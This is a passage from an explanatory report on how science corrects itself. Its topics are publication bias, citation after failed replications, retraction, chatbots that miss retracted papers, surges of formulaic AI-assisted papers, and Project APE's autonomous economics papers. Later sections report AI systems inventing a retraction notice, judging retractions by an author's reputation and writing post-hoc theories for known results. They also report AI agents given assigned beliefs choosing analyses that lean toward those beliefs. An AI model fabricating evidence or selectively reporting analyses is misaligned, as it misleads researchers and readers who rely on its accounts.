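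Critics reply that none of this shows whether a result will hold elsewhere. The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argue that a trial can show that a policy worked for the people in the trial, but that using the policy in another place requires some understanding of why it worked. In the Kenyan schools, more than nine in ten pupils had worms, and the same pills would do much less good where few children are infected. Dube and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons across state borders may not apply to other areas. In *The Employment Effects of Minimum Wages*, Neumark calls past research "quite uninformative" about the much higher minimum wages that some American states were introducing.

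Policies can also stop working when they are expanded. In earlier trials run by charities, hiring extra teachers on short-term contracts had raised pupils' test scores. When Kenya planned to do this nationally, Tessa Bold and co-authors randomly assigned some schools to a version run by a charity and others to one run by the government. Scores rose under the charity's version but not under the government's.

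Even a well-run policy can have different effects at full scale than in a small trial. Housing vouchers for a few thousand families hardly change the neighbourhoods the families move to, but vouchers for every poor family could raise rents and fill local schools. A small experiment cannot measure those effects, and a government that introduces a policy everywhere at once has no untreated group for comparison. Introducing it region by region allows a comparison, but only for effects that appear before the last region joins.

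## What happens after a claim fails its check

A failed check corrects a field only if the people who rely on the claim find out about it. Somebody has to publish the failure, and the journal may then attach a correction to the original paper or retract (formally withdraw) it. Other researchers have to stop citing the claim, and it has to come out of reviews, guidelines and textbooks. Finally, doctors, officials and the public have to change what they do or believe.

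### Publishing the failure

Publication bias can stop the process at the first step. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models how a false claim becomes accepted fact when too few negative results are published. In the model, researchers test one claim repeatedly. Readers start with some degree of belief in it and revise that belief after each published study, wrongly assuming that they see every study. They stop when they are confident enough to accept or reject the claim.

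As in Pauker's calculation, each published positive result multiplies the odds that the claim is true by power divided by the false-positive rate, or (1 − β)/α. Each negative result multiplies them by β/(1 − α). With power of 0.8 and a 5% false-positive rate, a positive result multiplies the odds by 16 and a negative one divides them by 4.75.

Suppose tutoring is useless, readers start with even odds that it works, and 100 teams test it. Five teams get a positive result by chance and publish it, and 95 get a negative result. If all 95 publish, negative studies outnumber positive ones by 19 to 1. If only one in ten of the 95 publishes, readers see five positive studies and about ten negative ones, which almost cancel out because a positive result moves the odds much further than a negative one. If only one in twenty publishes, readers see about five of each, and the more they read, the more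 confident they become in the false claim that tutoring works.

The table shows the chance that readers end up accepting the useless tutoring as effective. Under the weak standard, they accept a claim at 90% confidence and reject it at 10%. Under the strict standard, the thresholds are 99.9% and 0.1%.

| Negative results published | Share of published studies that are positive | False claim accepted, weak standard | False claim accepted, strict standard |
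|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5% | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| One in ten | 34% | 49% | About 40% |
| One in twenty | 51% | 73% | About 90% |

Under the weak standard, one positive study is enough if it appears first, because it raises belief from 50% to 94%. Demanding more evidence works very well if researchers publish everything, barely helps if they publish only a tenth of their negative results, and makes matters worse if they publish only a twentieth.

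Real publication rates for negative results can be this low. Nissen and colleagues cite a review of antidepressant trials registered with the FDA, in which 37 of 38 positive trials were published as positive. Only 3 of 24 negative trials were published as negative, and another 5 were published as positive. If p-hacking raises the false-positive rate to 25% but readers believe it is 5%, false claims can become accepted even when every negative result is published.

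A negative result may be easier to publish once the claim it contradicts is famous, because the result is then surprising. In evolutionary ecology, the first papers on whether symmetrical animals are more attractive to mates all reported strong links, and negative findings appeared later. When Nissen and colleagues added this pattern to the model, fewer false claims became accepted. The model treats acceptance as final, but researchers can reopen a settled question, as the large replication projects did.

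### Citations after a failed replication

Citations are the easiest way to measure whether researchers respond to a failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, followed 80 papers from three of the replication projects described earlier, in psychology, economics and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. The gap did not change significantly after the replications came out. In a large sample of later papers that cited the failed findings, only 12% acknowledged the failure.

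Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers and editors hold interesting results to a lower standard. Experts who bet on the replications predicted fairly well which findings would hold up, so reviewers might have had similar doubts. But they acknowledge that their data cannot establish the cause. Surprising results are more likely to be flukes and also attract more attention, so papers that fail to replicate could get more attention even if reviewers treated every paper alike.

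Critics raised other problems in *nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), a post on Gelman's blog that shares the paper's title. The press release described papers that failed to replicate as cited "153 times more", but the finding was 153 more citations. Carol Ting objected to sorting papers into two groups by whether one replication reached significance, since a single failure does not show that a finding is false. A reader asked whether the replication projects had picked famous papers that looked doubtful, which would create a link between fame and failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had chosen these three projects because the projects selected papers by objective criteria. They also mention an earlier analysis that pooled replication projects without adjusting for differences between them and found that papers with weaker replication results had slightly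 fewer citations. The size and even the direction of the gap may therefore depend on how the papers are compared.

In a larger study, *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) did find a fall in citations. They compared the citations of 228 psychology papers before and after a failed replication. They estimated that the failure reduced citations by 14% on average, from about 24 a year to 21, and that the reduction grew over time. A typical paper was published in 2007 and failed to replicate in 2017, so researchers had already been using it for a decade.

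That study had no comparison group of papers that replicated successfully. In Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's data, citations fell below their earlier trend after the replications for both the papers that failed and those that succeeded, which suggests that some of the 14% may have had other causes. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (von Hippel, 2022) compared the two groups, using 98 papers from 2008 that the 2015 psychology project had tried to replicate. Failure reduced citations by only 5% to 9% relative to success, which was not statistically significant. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also cited its replication.

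Total citations could hide a change in how later papers describe a finding. *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* (Hardwicke and co-authors, 2021) examined four prominent findings that large multi-laboratory replications had contradicted. After the replications, favourable citations fell slightly and unfavourable ones rose slightly.

Economics journals sometimes print a critique as a formal comment on the original article, as the *American Economic Review* did with the New Jersey minimum wage study. In *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer examined comments published in that journal between 2010 and 2020. Other researchers rarely cited the comments and kept citing the original papers as before, even when a comment had found substantial problems. The working-paper version covers 56 comments, 37 of which drew a reply from the original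 authors. Ankel-Peters and his co-authors also surveyed both sides, who often disagreed about whether the original contribution was still valid.

A researcher can keep citing a disputed finding without ignoring evidence, because the replication may be the flawed study. *Confounds in “Failed” Replications* (2019) describes cases from the 2015 psychology project in which the original authors found problems in the replication's data. Most of their responses are now posted online with the replication records, but the records still list the studies as failures.

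### Retraction

Retraction is a much clearer signal, because the journal withdraws the paper. Clancy's *Does Science Self-Correct?* describes a 2012 study that compared retracted biomedical papers with papers published immediately before and after them in the same journals. Citations of the retracted papers quickly fell behind. Fraud can also have a lasting effect on citations. Citations of Diederik Stapel, a Dutch psychologist exposed in 2011 for inventing data, had fallen to 27% of their peak by 2024, according to Replication Index's *Citation Counts in Psychological Science After the Bubble Burst* (2024). Part of that fall would have happened anyway, since most papers attract fewer citations as they age.

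But retraction covers few of the claims that fail a check. Journals normally reserve it for misconduct or serious error, and an honest study that fails to replicate stays in the literature unmarked. Retraction can also take years. In 1998 *The Lancet* published Andrew Wakefield's paper suggesting a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, and it retracted the paper in 2010. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* describes a more ordinary case, a breast cancer paper published in 2021 and retracted in May 2025, after about four years in which other researchers could build on it.

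Some authors keep citing a paper after its retraction, even favourably. They may have saved a copy before the notice appeared, or copied the reference from somebody else's bibliography.

### Reviews, practice and belief

A retracted trial can continue to distort the result of a review that pooled it with others. Somebody has to notice the retraction, redo the calculation and tell the committees whose guidelines relied on the old result. Textbooks may change even more slowly, because they often depend on one famous study. *Psychology, replication & beyond* (2016) quotes the psychologist Roger Giner-Sorolla's complaint that textbooks, press reports and narrative reviews treat a single influential article as conclusive, without requiring independent replication.

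Medical practice sometimes changes quickly, as hormone prescribing did after the 2002 trial. A small replication in a psychology journal has no comparable publicity.

People are also more likely to abandon a claim if its authors do. *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings* (2013) reports two experiments in which belief in a finding dropped sharply when its original authors acknowledged that new data had invalidated it. Authors have good reasons to resist making that acknowledgment, since their reputations may depend on the finding and the new study may be wrong.

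### Chatbots and retracted papers

Some readers now get research findings from a chatbot or an AI literature tool. A language model can answer from its training text, which stops at a certain date, or search for documents when it receives a question. Models that rely on training alone have done poorly in tests.

*Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea, 2025) tested ChatGPT 4o-mini on 217 prominent papers that had been retracted or seriously questioned. ChatGPT assessed the quality of each paper 30 times. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 of the reports gave the paper a high rating.

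The model might have had the information but omitted it because the request was about quality. So in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three models directly whether papers had been retracted. The models had no internet access and were given the titles and abstracts of 161 papers from the same collection, all retracted before October 2023, well before the models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B identified 18% as retracted, Google's Gemma 3 27B 16%, and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%. The models usually replied that nothing in the text indicated a retraction, as if they had only searched the abstract for the word. These were famous cases, and the models would probably do worse on obscure ones.

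False alarms were rare, at about 0.1% of answers about sound papers, but they could be convincing. One model invented a retraction notice for a sound mathematics paper, with a journal, a list of plagiarised sources and a signature from the editor.

False alarms were much more common in a test that showed chatbots the authors' names. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes how, in 2025, Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with a very long record of retractions, and 50 were papers of his that had not been retracted. The rest were by other people called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly labelled almost 18% of Boldt's unretracted papers as retracted, compared with about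 4.5% of his namesakes' papers. The difference suggests the chatbots were partly guessing from his reputation.

### Whether search and retraction databases help

In principle, a tool that searches for papers can also find their retraction notices. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested the free versions of nine AI tools between June and September 2025. They used 15 retracted papers, made up of the ten most cited in Retraction Watch's database and five recently retracted. For each paper, they asked the tools for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and then asked whether it had been retracted and why.

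ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for 8 of the 15 papers, followed by Claude with 7. Three tools sold specifically for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did not get all five right for any paper. SciSpace included 8 of the 15 papers in its topic overviews without a warning, compared with 2 for Microsoft Copilot. Repeating a question also changed some answers. For Consensus, it changed the score about a quarter of the time.

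The scoring was strict, since an answer that called a paper "controversial" without mentioning the retraction counted as wrong. The test used only 15 papers, so small differences between tools mean little, and the companies have since updated many of these products. Outdated data is a plausible reason the research tools failed. Labenbacher and colleagues note that several of them rely on their own stored databases, which they do not regularly update from sources such as PubMed, the American index of medical papers.

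Whether a tool flags a retraction also depends on how much has been written about it. The librarian Aaron Tay tried eight tools on a widely discussed retracted paper from 2020 about mentoring in science. He reports in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* that some of them, including Elicit and the "deep research" modes of general chatbots, flagged the retraction. He also points out that better searching does not help when a user uploads a PDF saved before the retraction, because the file contains no notice and the tool may summarise it as sound.

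A chatbot that rarely relies on retracted papers is not necessarily careful. *AI misuse of retracted literature* asked three chatbots one question about each of 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based its answer on a retracted paper 74 times, Grok 3 53 times and DeepSeek once. ChatGPT was also the best at finding the specific article behind a question, so DeepSeek may have avoided the retracted papers only because it did not find them.

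A routine software check can fix part of the problem. Most journal articles have a unique identifier, so a tool can compare every paper it retrieves with an up-to-date list of retractions before it writes an answer. Retractions are often already marked online. When MSK Library tested three research tools on the breast cancer paper, both the publisher's website and PubMed had marked it as retracted.

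A list of retracted papers would miss most of the findings that failed to replicate, because nobody retracted them. To warn a reader about one, a tool has to find the replication, connect it to the original and judge which study is better. If only 12% of later papers that cite a failed finding mention the failure, a model trained on those papers, or one that retrieves a few of them, will mostly encounter the original claim with no mention of the failure.

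### Repeating a claim or correcting it sooner

A popular chatbot can repeat an outdated claim to millions of people, more than a typical textbook reaches. If a researcher asks it for a literature review and copies a reference to a retracted paper into a new paper without checking it, the retracted paper gains a citation that appears to be independent. Later models may train on the new paper, and search tools may retrieve it.

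Chatbots' wide reach could also help spread corrections. A printed textbook cannot change until its next edition, and guidelines can lag years behind the research. A chatbot that searches the web could report a retraction the day after the journal posts it. ChatGPT 5 correctly explained why a paper had been retracted in at least 8 of 15 cases, but only after researchers asked. A student who wants a summary of the topic has no reason to ask about retractions, so an unprompted warning matters more.

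Speed also creates a risk when the new evidence is disputed, as with the FDA's 2026 change to the hormone therapy labels. A model trained before the change and working offline would give a 52-year-old woman the old warning. A model that searched could give her the new label's information, but she would still need to know that the case for early treatment is uncertain.

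## How AI changes the number and quality of papers

Language models can also help write the papers that chatbots later summarise. The number of papers has grown especially fast in research using open health data, where anyone can download survey data and look for links between diseases and possible risk factors.

### Formulaic papers on open health data

The US government's National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) aims to interview and examine about 10,000 new people every two years. The latest round has more than 700 variables, and free software packages can fetch the data automatically. An author can pick one variable, such as vitamin D, and one condition, such as depression, adjust for age, sex and smoking, and report whether the two are linked. Swapping in another variable or condition produces another paper from the same template, and critics call these papers formulaic.

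*Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) found 341 formulaic papers in 147 journals. Together, the journals published about 4 a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. The search required particular words in the title, so it probably missed many others.

Some of these papers repeat each other. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, 2025) found 411 NHANES papers that studied the same exposure and outcome as at least one other paper. Three exposure-outcome pairs had six papers each. The number of overlapping papers rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of papers using NHANES only doubled. If two papers use the same survey rounds, the second is not a replication, though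 a reader may take it for independent support.

Depression was the most popular condition in the 2025 search, with 28 papers that each reported a significant link to some factor. None of them allowed for the tests in the other 27. Suchak and colleagues treated all 28 as one large search and applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the findings it accepts. The procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each rank its own threshold:

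threshold for the kth smallest p-value = 0.05 × k / (28 × 3.93)

The 3.93 is the sum of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/28, and it allows for tests that are related to one another. The procedure finds the largest p-value that is below its threshold, then counts that finding and every one with a smaller p-value as significant. The 13th smallest p-value was 0.002, for inflammatory bowel disease, and its threshold was 0.0059. The next two were both 0.008, just above their thresholds, and the rest were 0.02 or more. So 13 of the 28 links remained significant.

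That result depends heavily on the 3.93. Without it, all 28 links would have survived, because the largest p-value was 0.044 and its threshold would have been 0.05. Including it is like assuming that researchers ran about 110 tests and published the 28 that worked. They may well have run that many, since they had hundreds of variables to choose from, but nobody knows the real number. Suchak and colleagues acknowledge that any count would be contentious.

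The p-values are also suspicious, since 13 of the 28 lie between 0.02 and 0.05. If every link were real and every study had 80% power, about 15% of significant p-values would fall in that range. If no link were real, 60% would. The actual share is 46%, which suggests false positives, low power, selective analysis or a mix of these.

### Whether AI caused the growth

In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) looked for similar surges in papers mentioning 36 health datasets. They used OpenAlex, an open index of research, to count the papers with each dataset in the title or abstract, and fitted a standard forecasting model, ARIMA, to the yearly counts from 2014 to 2022. The model predicts each year's change from the previous year's change and the error in the previous prediction. They flagged a dataset if its 2025 count was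 above the 95% interval around the forecast.

Five datasets had too few papers or too short a history. Of the other 31, nine broke their trend.

| Dataset | Contents | Papers in 2025 as a multiple of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| CDC WONDER | US public health statistics, including deaths | 17.4 |
| TriNetX | Patient records from a commercial network | 8.0 |
| FAERS | Reports of drug side effects sent to the FDA | 5.6 |
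| FinnGen | Genetic and health data from Finland | 5.5 |
| Global Burden of Disease | Estimates of illness and death by country | 3.2 |
| CHARLS | A survey of older people in China | 2.9 |
| NHANES | The American health survey described above | 2.4 |
| UK Biobank | Health and genetic data on British volunteers | 2.3 |
| MIMIC | Intensive-care records | 2.3 |

The number of papers using these nine datasets rose from 7,655 in 2022 to 23,005 in 2025. The forecast for 2025 was about 11,400, so roughly half of that year's papers were above the trend. Titles also became more alike. The share of CDC WONDER papers with "trends" in the title rose from 20% in 2022 to 69% in 2025.

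The growth coincided with the spread of chatbots, but this doesn't prove that AI caused it. The number of single-factor NHANES papers had already risen from about 4 a year to about 30 when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Authors could write those papers with a template and the free software. The number of papers also rose above its earlier trend at different times for different datasets, in 2023 for NHANES and in 2024 for FAERS. For 22 of the 31 datasets it did not rise above the trend at all, although researchers who used them had the same chatbots.

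Career incentives may explain part of the pattern. Papers from China on the nine datasets grew 4.2-fold, compared with 1.9-fold elsewhere, and Spick and colleagues point to differences in how researchers are rewarded. But the growth in TriNetX papers was mostly American. Some growth may also have good causes, such as new UK Biobank data releases. The forecasts are uncertain because each is based on only nine yearly counts, some from the pandemic.

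Spick and colleagues suspect paper mills, businesses that mass-produce papers and sell authorship of them. They acknowledge that they cannot tell from publication counts whether the papers came from mills or from individuals working alone with a chatbot. AI probably sped up a practice that was already growing, since templates had made the analysis quick and chatbots made the writing quick too. It is unknown how much of the excess would have appeared without AI.

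### More tests without more discoveries

Making hypotheses easier to test does not by itself make findings less reliable. The first row of the table is the earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses, with power of 0.8 and a 5% threshold. The other rows show what happens if AI lets the researchers test 10,000.

| Hypotheses tested | Share that are true | True positives | False positives | Positive predictive value |
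|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |

If the new hypotheses are as good as the old ones, discoveries and errors both increase tenfold and the share of findings that are true stays the same. In the last row, the researchers had already thought of all the true hypotheses, so the 9,000 extra tests add 450 false positives and no discoveries.

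Health data papers are probably closer to the last row, because an author who works through a list of variables will soon run out of plausible ones. Writing up a result used to take weeks, which gave researchers a reason to drop links that made little sense. If a chatbot can draft the paper in minutes, they have less reason to drop any of the 575 significant results.

Researchers could bring the positive predictive value back to 64% by lowering the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0045, but they would need about 70% more participants to keep power at 0.8. Researchers using an existing survey cannot recruit more people. They could instead test the 575 results again in other survey rounds, since NHANES recruits new people each time and the median paper in the 2025 search used only two rounds. About 64 true and 25 false findings would pass this second test, which would raise the positive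 predictive value to 72%.

Neither remedy deals with confounding. The arithmetic assumes that if a hypothesis is false, the two variables are unrelated, but in a health survey many variables are linked through age, income or general ill health. If people with depression eat less fruit, their vitamin C intake will be lower in every round of the survey, whether or not vitamin C affects depression.

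### Submissions and polished writing

Journals in many fields are receiving more papers. *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026), by Josh Dahl, who runs the journal submission system ScholarOne, reports that submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were 33% higher than a year earlier, after growth of 17% the year before. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of papers that editors rejected without peer review rose by 72%, while decisions of all kinds rose by 43%.

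These figures overstate the growth in research. An author whose paper is rejected usually sends it to another journal, so more rejections lead to more submissions of the same papers. Dahl also reports that submissions rose by 81% at journals that had received fewer than 15 in the same quarter of 2025, compared with 20% at the largest. Careless authors may be targeting journals with few staff, but some of the small journals probably had an unusually quiet quarter in 2025, and their submissions would have risen anyway.

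The management journal *Organization Science* received 42% more submissions after ChatGPT's release, according to WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals*. Its editors ran the AI-text detector Pangram on 6,957 submissions and more than 10,000 reviews from a five-year period that began about two years before the release. Writing quality fell as submissions rose, and the papers with the least AI-written text were the most likely to be published. The detector flagged AI text in more than 30% of reviews, and the flagged reviews were harder to read and focused less on data.

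The link between AI text and rejection does not show that AI made any paper worse, because authors with weak results or little experience may rely on AI more. The evidence also comes from a single journal, *Organization Science*, and economics looks different. In *How do we know if writing is AI?*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) used the same detector on economics working papers. It flagged at least one 300-word passage in about a quarter of National Bureau of Economic Research papers and nearly half of those on the preprint server arXiv, up from almost none in 2022. But he had earlier found little evidence of a boom in the number of economics papers, so many economists seem to be using AI to write papers they would have written anyway.

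Individual researchers who use AI seem to produce more. Keigo Kusumegi and co-authors (*Science*, 2025) analysed three large collections of preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, and found that researchers posted more manuscripts once they began using language models. Anthropic, which sells a coding agent, likewise reports in *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) that social scientists who use such agents post more working papers. In both cases, the most productive researchers may have been the first to adopt the tools.

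Kusumegi and co-authors also found that good writing had become a poor guide to a paper's merit. Complex, polished prose used to be more common in stronger papers because it took skill and effort to write, so editors and readers could use it as a rough sign of careful research. A chatbot can write equally polished prose about a careful trial and a chance correlation.

AI can also write theories to fit results that have already been found. Robert Novy-Marx and Mihail Velikov, who study finance, searched company accounts for signals that might predict which shares would do well. According to Penn State, they started with more than 30,000 signals. They narrowed these down to 95 new ones and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 write four papers about each, with a different theoretical explanation for the same result in each paper. Moneycab's *KI erstellt blitzschnell wissenschaftliche Werke* says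 that the 380 papers took 12 hours, or about two minutes each. Claude wrote every explanation after the result was known, but a reader who saw only one of the four papers might think that the theory had predicted the result.

References are another traditional sign of care. An audit in *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz and colleagues, described in Fortune (2026), checked 97 million citations in nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. It found more than 4,000 references to works that do not exist, in nearly 3,000 papers, with a sharp rise in 2024. That is only about one paper in 800, and AI did not invent all of the false references. But an invented reference shows that nobody checked that part of the paper, and the same part of a paper may have gone unchecked even when its references are real.

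### Help with language and help with claims

A researcher in Seoul who has finished a tutoring study might ask a chatbot to correct her English, which leaves the effect of tutoring, the p-value and the number of pupils unchanged. Another researcher might ask an AI agent to search a school database for anything linked to test scores and write up what it finds. A detector of AI-written text could flag both papers, even though AI chose the claim only in the second.

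Researchers very commonly use language models to help with their writing. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) estimated that at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024 were written with the help of language models. They projected how often each word should have appeared from its use in 2021 and 2022, then looked for words that appeared far more often. "Delves" was 28 times as common as expected. Most of the excess words were stylistic, whereas the words that surged during the pandemic, such as "coronavirus", were about the subject matter. The true share is probably higher, because the method misses abstracts that were written with a language model but contain none of the excess words.

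The minimum estimates were about 5% for Britain and Australia and 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan. Researchers who learned English as a second language have more to gain from cheap, immediate editing. Before chatbots, they had to pay a professional, find a willing colleague or risk having a sound study rejected for its grammar. Kusumegi and co-authors also found that language models reduced barriers for these researchers. But some of the gap between countries may not be real, because native speakers may be better at spotting and deleting words that chatbots overuse.

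If difficulty with writing used to keep sound studies out of journals, some of the growth in submissions is a benefit. Journals that treated AI text as a mark of poor research would lose that benefit by rejecting good papers along with the bad. In *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny*, Ide and Nakayama (2026) similarly argue that it is hard to tell whether formulaic papers come from bad intentions or inexperience, and that broad restrictions on open data could discourage early-stage research.

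Researchers have adopted more advanced tools less evenly. In Anthropic's survey of 1,260 social scientists in early 2026, 81% had tried chatbots for research but only 20% had adopted coding agents. Researchers at top universities were 40% more likely than others to use coding agents, and researchers with typically male names were twice as likely to use them as those with typically female names. AI may therefore narrow the gap between researchers in writing but widen it in data analysis.

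### Project APE

Some systems now handle everything from the research question to the finished paper. The largest in economics is Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation), which David Yanagizawa-Drott runs at the University of Zurich's Social Catalyst Lab. Governments never rigorously evaluate most of their policies, and the project aims to find out whether AI can. Its papers include one on how Switzerland's ban on second homes affected construction and another on how Egyptian manufacturers fared after the currency fell in 2016.

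In February 2026, a person still had to begin each Project APE paper by answering a few questions, such as which policy area to study, which statistical method to use and how adventurous the topic should be (Big Muddy Blog, 2026). According to Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE*, an AI agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, then proposes research questions, downloads public data, writes and runs the analysis code, and drafts the paper. If the data are unavailable, it is supposed to switch to a different question instead of inventing figures. Eleven models from seven providers help rank ideas and review the drafts' theory, charts and prose. The agent then revises the paper. Other software scans the code for fabricated data and reruns the analysis, and papers that fail these checks lose points.

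Finished papers enter a tournament against articles from leading economics journals. An AI judge reads two papers without being told who wrote them and picks the better one. It then judges the pair again in the opposite order, because models can favour whichever text comes first. Each paper gets a rating, which rises when it beats strong opponents. The judge is a Google model, since a model may favour writing by similar models.

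In February 2026 the project had 264 papers, which won 3.5% of their matches against published work. By 13 April it had 1,000, with about 12 new papers added a day. *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026) reports average ratings on that date of 1,263 for the AI papers and 1,743 for 41 human papers. On the chess rating scale, a 480-point gap means that the weaker side wins about 6% of the time. The human papers had already passed peer review at some of the most selective journals in the field, so unpublished papers by ordinary economists would be a fairer comparison.

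Zampa also tested whether the AI papers did better on familiar topics. He used a language model to place each paper's abstract on a map of 1.7 million economics abstracts, where similar texts lie close together, and measured how crowded the area around it was. Among AI papers, an increase of one standard deviation in crowding was associated with 45 more rating points (95% confidence interval 7 to 83), enough to raise a paper's chance of winning an even match from 50% to 56%. Among human papers, the difference was 11 points and could easily have been due to chance.

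AI agents may do better work where they have more examples to learn from, or the judge may give higher scores to papers on topics more familiar to it. Zampa favours the first explanation, because a judge with that bias should also give higher scores to human papers on familiar topics. But the estimate for human papers is based on only 41 papers and is too imprecise to rule out the bias. Its confidence interval runs from −34 to 56 points, which includes the 45 points found for AI papers.

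*The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) suggests that AI-generated papers are worse than published ones mainly because their ideas are weaker. It compares 912 APE papers with 41 published ones, using AI models to score ideas and execution separately, and attributes about 71% of the quality gap to ideas. It also finds that 74% of the AI papers relied mainly on difference-in-differences, the method used in the New Jersey minimum wage study. This is also a kind of formulaic research, although each paper is about a different policy.

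Jason Furman built another system like APE in August 2026. His *AI-Generated Economics Papers* presents five papers that Claude wrote with it from brief prompts, including a 65-page study of whether data centres raise local electricity prices. The system records its analysis plan before it has any results, but Furman warns that nobody has verified the papers.

### What an AI judge cannot establish

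A tournament win shows that one model, acting as judge, rated one paper above another under the instructions it had. Those instructions tell the judge to reward credible methods, even when the result is null, and questions that challenge conventional wisdom. The judge may therefore reward flukes, as an editor who favours surprising results might. Its training data may also have included the published papers or earlier drafts of them, which could lead it to rate the human papers higher than a reader new to them would.

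AI papers can score well for execution and still contain serious mistakes. In *The Ideation Bottleneck*, they scored 3.84 out of 5 for execution, not far below the 4.38 for published papers. But *AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?*, an article from *The Economist* in the Hindustan Times, reports that Yanagizawa-Drott and his colleague Olaf Willner ran an AI verifier on 1,000 APE papers and found at least one severe error in 842 of them. Some of these errors invalidated the main result. The scorer and the verifier may have applied different standards, and the verifier may have raised false alarms. Only people who know the data and methods can say how often each was right. In February the project planned to have people evaluate the papers once there were 1,000, but AI did the check that found these errors.

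Even a perfect reader could not tell whether most of these papers are right, because no paper can show what would have happened without the policy. *Project APE* (2026), a catalogue entry, reports that the project warns against using its papers to make policy. To learn whether the Swiss ban reduced construction, someone would have to check the building records, find out what else changed in the affected towns at the same time, and look for a similar ban elsewhere.

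## AI agents and the choice among possible analyses

An AI agent that evaluates a policy has to choose whom to include, how to measure the outcome and which other factors to adjust for. Project APE's agents make these choices for every paper, and a reader mostly sees the analysis the agent settled on. Human researchers face the same choices, and even experienced ones can reach very different results from the same data.

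### Seventy-three teams and one question

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams the same data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The data came from an international survey that asks people whether government should provide things such as jobs, health care and housing. Of the 161 researchers, 83% had taught data analysis and 70% had published on the subject or the methods. The study's design also freed them from the usual pressure to produce a striking result.

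Their estimates still ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones. Breznau and colleagues recorded every decision they could identify in each team's work, expecting those decisions to explain the differences. But more than 95% of the variation remained unexplained, according to the abstract listed by DeZIM, a German migration research centre.

Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, argued that the result was less alarming than it looked. The teams could choose among several measures of immigration and six measures of policy support, so they were testing several hypotheses rather than one. Most estimates were close to zero, in line with an earlier study that had mostly found no effect. Much of the variation was also between analyses by the same team, and researchers routinely report that kind of variation. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to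 Engzell*, answered that they had wanted to recreate a common situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and some data that might suit it, and had not set out to find the best test or replicate the earlier study. Engzell accepted that much published work is just as vague about what it is testing.

Analyses of the data have differed on whether the researchers' politics mattered. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, note that the 2022 study found no strong link between teams' prior beliefs and their results. George Borjas and Breznau reanalysed the data in 2026 and found one. Anti-immigration teams tended to report that immigration lowers support for welfare, and pro-immigration teams tended to report the opposite. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, put the average gap between the two sides at 2.8 percentage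 points of support for each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population, based on the 42 teams with a stated position.

### Assigning opposite beliefs to agents

Miao and colleagues then tested whether AI agents would split in the same way. They used Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and gave each agent a short description of a scientist with strong views. One scientist wanted tougher immigration laws and thought immigration undermines support for welfare. The researchers told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and did not ask for any particular result.

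The experiment covered four questions on which published studies conflict: whether immigration affects support for welfare, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. The two assigned beliefs differed on the direction of the effect for immigration and coffee, and on whether there was an effect for the other two questions.

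Each agent ran ten rounds of ten specifications. A specification is one complete set of choices about the outcome, sample, adjustments and statistical model. The agent looked at each round's results before deciding what to try next. After 100 specifications, it picked one to report. Miao and colleagues ran 20 agents on each side of each question, which gave them 160 reports.

On immigration, the two sides' estimates differed by an average of 2.0 percentage points, or 72% of the gap between the human teams. On the other three questions, the agents also split by assigned belief. Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures randomly among countries and years, which removed any systematic link with public attitudes. A gap of 0.8 points remained, which must have come from the agents' choices because both sides had the same shuffled data.

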